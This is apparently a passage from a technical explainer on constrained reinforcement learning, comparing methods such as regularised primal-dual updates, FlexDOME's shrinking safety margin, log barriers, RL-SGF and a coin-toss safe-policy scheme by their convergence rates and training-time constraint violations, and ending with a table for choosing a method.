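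By this count, producing a single policy with the nested method takes about as much work as producing a mixture. But the count ignores large constants. In the earlier example with total costs between 0 and 10, the mixture bound needed 1,600 updates for an error of 0.5, while ε^(−2) alone gives four.

The methods also differ in whether they assume that every state can be a starting state, which is false for a robot that always starts from its charging station. The October results do not make this assumption. Lu and colleagues list it as a requirement of the augmented Lagrangian method and of Ding and colleagues' regularised method. But Ding and colleagues state that their method does not need it, and their theorem does not include it.

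The table counts evaluations of the current policy's gradient, each made with exact action values. A designer can compute exact values if they know the environment's transition probabilities and can calculate with them. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate the values, and the errors can accumulate. In the October analysis with γ = 0.9, a constant error in the estimates can lead to a policy whose action values are below the best ones by up to 180 times that error.

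Learning from data instead of exact evaluations can also change the exponent. For the regularised method of Müller and colleagues, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* puts the requirement at ε^(−14) episodes, compared with ε^(−10) exact evaluations. The same paper improves the episode requirement to ε^(−6) with a sharper analysis. At ε = 0.1, that is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion. A mixture's average error falls as 1/√K even when the agent learns from K episodes, which suggests 100 episodes by the same calculation. A guarantee for the last policy still requires far more data than one for a mixture.

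### Policies too large for a table

Large problems need policies with fewer parameters than there are states and actions. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) proved a rate of ε^(−4) for a broad class of such policies with one constraint, which is 10,000 gradient evaluations at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

Their result assumes that the policy is Fisher non-degenerate, meaning that every change of parameters noticeably changes the action probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) showed in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that this assumption fails for log-linear policies, which set action probabilities from a weighted sum of features. It also fails for any network in which some change of weights leaves the policy unchanged.

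For log-linear policies, Lu and colleagues proved a rate of ε^(−3.5) without this assumption, but the features must represent the action values to within about ε⁴, or 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. If the features are too coarse for this, extra training does not help. Mondal and Aggarwal's result requires an approximation error of at most about ε⁶, although the two papers measure this error differently.

The linear version in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* also handles exploration, which most earlier results for parameterised policies left out. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

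Having a single final policy is especially important for language models because of their size. A February 2026 paper proposed an optimistic primal-dual method for aligning language models under constraints. For parameterised policies, which include every practical language model, the method guarantees only that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum. If the constraint limits harmful answers, for example, the final model may stay slightly over the limit however long training continues, so a developer would still have to measure how often it gives such answers.

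### A safety margin that shrinks during training

Regularisation stops the oscillation but can leave the final policy slightly over the limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds a safety margin that offsets this error at every stage of training. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, runs the regularised updates against a limit that starts stricter than the real one and gradually loosens towards it.

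In episode t, the violation is at most

max(0, A√Φ_t + Bτ_t − m_t),

where Φ_t is the distance from the current regularised solution, m_t is the margin, and A and B are constants. The first two terms shrink as the agent learns. FlexDOME makes the margin shrink no faster than they do, so it eventually covers them in every single episode. Earlier methods chose margins whose sum covered the sum of the violations, which still allowed good episodes to offset bad ones.

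The strong violation over T episodes then grows at most logarithmically. The tradeoff is a total reward loss that grows as T^(5/6), because the margin and τ both shrink as t^(−1/6). Halving them takes 64 times as many episodes.

A nearly constant total violation can still be very large. The proof allows any violation until the margin is small enough for the tightened problem to be solvable. For episodes of five steps, this phase lasts about 20 million episodes even if we set the unspecified constants to 1. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 in their experiments because it was too cautious. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero on random problems with 20 states and five actions. It lost slightly more reward than an earlier regularised method when the limit was fixed. The oscillation returned when regularisation was removed.

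Zuo and colleagues also prove that, after about ε^(−4) updates with constant settings, the last policy has no constraint violation and a reward loss of order ε. That rate appears to leave out sampling error. An agent that learns from data would need about ε^(−6) episodes, according to the paper's bound on that error.

FlexDOME needs an estimate of how much slack some policy could achieve, because this sets the cap on the multipliers, but it does not need a known safe policy. It also makes a random draw safer, because once the strong violation levels off, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any given amount falls in proportion to 1/T.

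### Keeping every training policy safe

Early violations are unacceptable when the agent trains on a real robot or a working power grid. An agent with no prior knowledge of its environment cannot avoid them, because it has to try an action to learn whether it is unsafe. Methods that stay safe throughout training therefore start with some prior knowledge, usually a policy that already meets the limits with a margin.

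Ni and Kamgarpour use a log barrier. Their algorithm maximises an objective of the form

J_0(π) + κ Σ_i log(d_i − J_i(π)),

where κ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as a cost approaches its limit, so sufficiently small steps never cross it. The logarithm is undefined for a policy at or above the limit, which is why training must start with a strictly safe one.

The best policy for this objective earns at most mκ less reward than the optimum, where m is the number of constraints. This is because it also maximises the ordinary Lagrangian with multipliers λ_i = κ/(d_i − J_i(π)), and each constraint adds exactly κ to that Lagrangian. In the bandit, the barrier leads to p = 0.3 − κ. A small κ brings the policy close to the limit, where the barrier's gradient becomes very steep, so steps have to be short and cost estimates accurate.

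RL-SGF, the safe gradient flow method of Mestres and colleagues, limits how much each step can raise the cost. It chooses the direction closest to the reward gradient for which the predicted cost rises by no more than a fixed share of the gap between the current cost and the limit. If the limit is 25, the current cost is 20 and the share is 10%, the next cost may be at most 20.5 and the one after that at most 20.95. The cost can therefore approach 25 but should not pass it. If a policy does exceed the limit, the same rule forces the cost down.

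Given enough episodes for the estimates, RL-SGF guarantees that each update turns a safe policy into another safe policy with high probability. If that probability is 99.9% per update, the chance that 1,500 updates all succeed can be as low as 22%. A random draw doesn't need every update to succeed, because it fails only if it picks an unsafe policy. But there is little reason to draw at random from a history as safe as RL-SGF's, since the early policies tend to get less reward than the last one.

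*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* obtains zero violation in a different way. Its agent knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's costs. Before each episode it proposes a new policy and calculates an upper bound on the new policy's cost. It then tosses a weighted coin to decide which of the two policies to run. With one constraint, the probability of running the safe policy is

ψ = (upper bound − limit) / (upper bound − cost of the safe policy)

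whenever the upper bound exceeds the limit, and zero otherwise. Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy costs 10 and the new policy may cost up to 40. Then ψ is 1/2. The expected cost before the toss is at most 25, but half the time the agent runs a policy that may cost 40.

The theorem states that every executed policy is safe with high probability, but by this formula that holds only if the coin toss counts as part of the policy. No episode relies on another to offset its cost, but within an episode the safe policy's cost can offset the new policy's. A designer who stored the new policies and drew one of them could therefore deploy a policy far over the limit.

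The method avoids the random draw by returning the single policy that corresponds to the average occupancy measure, which satisfies the constraints in expectation. Its optimality gap shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes, much faster than the last-iterate bounds for learning from data. The final averaging step uses the true transition probabilities, which the agent does not know, so a practical version would have to estimate them. The method is also tabular, so it does not extend directly to neural networks.

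A designer who knows a safe policy but not its costs can run it first to measure them. This takes about 2,000 episodes if episode costs range from 0 to 10, the policy stays 2 below the limit, T is a million and δ is 0.05. If the designer knows no safe policy, the algorithm can look for one, but the total violation is then a constant instead of zero.

### Choosing a method

The size of the problem, the source of the data and the meaning of the limit decide most cases.

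| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small problem with a known model | Linear programming or nested dual descent | Exact values are available |
| Small problem, unknown model, early violations acceptable | Regularised primal-dual method or FlexDOME | Many episodes are available |
| Training takes place on the real system | Log barrier, RL-SGF or the coin-toss method | A safe starting policy is known |
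| The limit applies to a total over many episodes | Mixture policy | Storage for several policies |
| Neural network with a good simulator | Filtered draw followed by a test | At least one stored policy passes |

A random draw has no advantage for a small, known problem, because a linear program gives a single optimal policy and nested dual descent approximates that policy without solving the full program.

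A filtered draw is still the better option for many neural network policies. The last-iterate theorems require conditions on how the policy represents actions, how it updates and how accurately it estimates values, and few networks meet them. The bound on the cost of a policy that passes the filter requires only accurate cost estimates, and designers can confirm it by running new test episodes with the policy they plan to deploy.

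Filtering and testing a saved history is also the natural choice when training has already finished, because it needs only new episodes. Switching to a regularised or optimistic method means training again, possibly for much longer. Retraining becomes worthwhile if the history contains no acceptable policy.

Designers can combine the approaches by training with regularisation or an augmented Lagrangian, keeping a small random sample of the admitted policies from late in training, and testing those along with the last policy. A tighter training limit is especially useful here, because training with regularisation tends to settle slightly above the limit, and a test with a confidence margin would then reject nearly every candidate.
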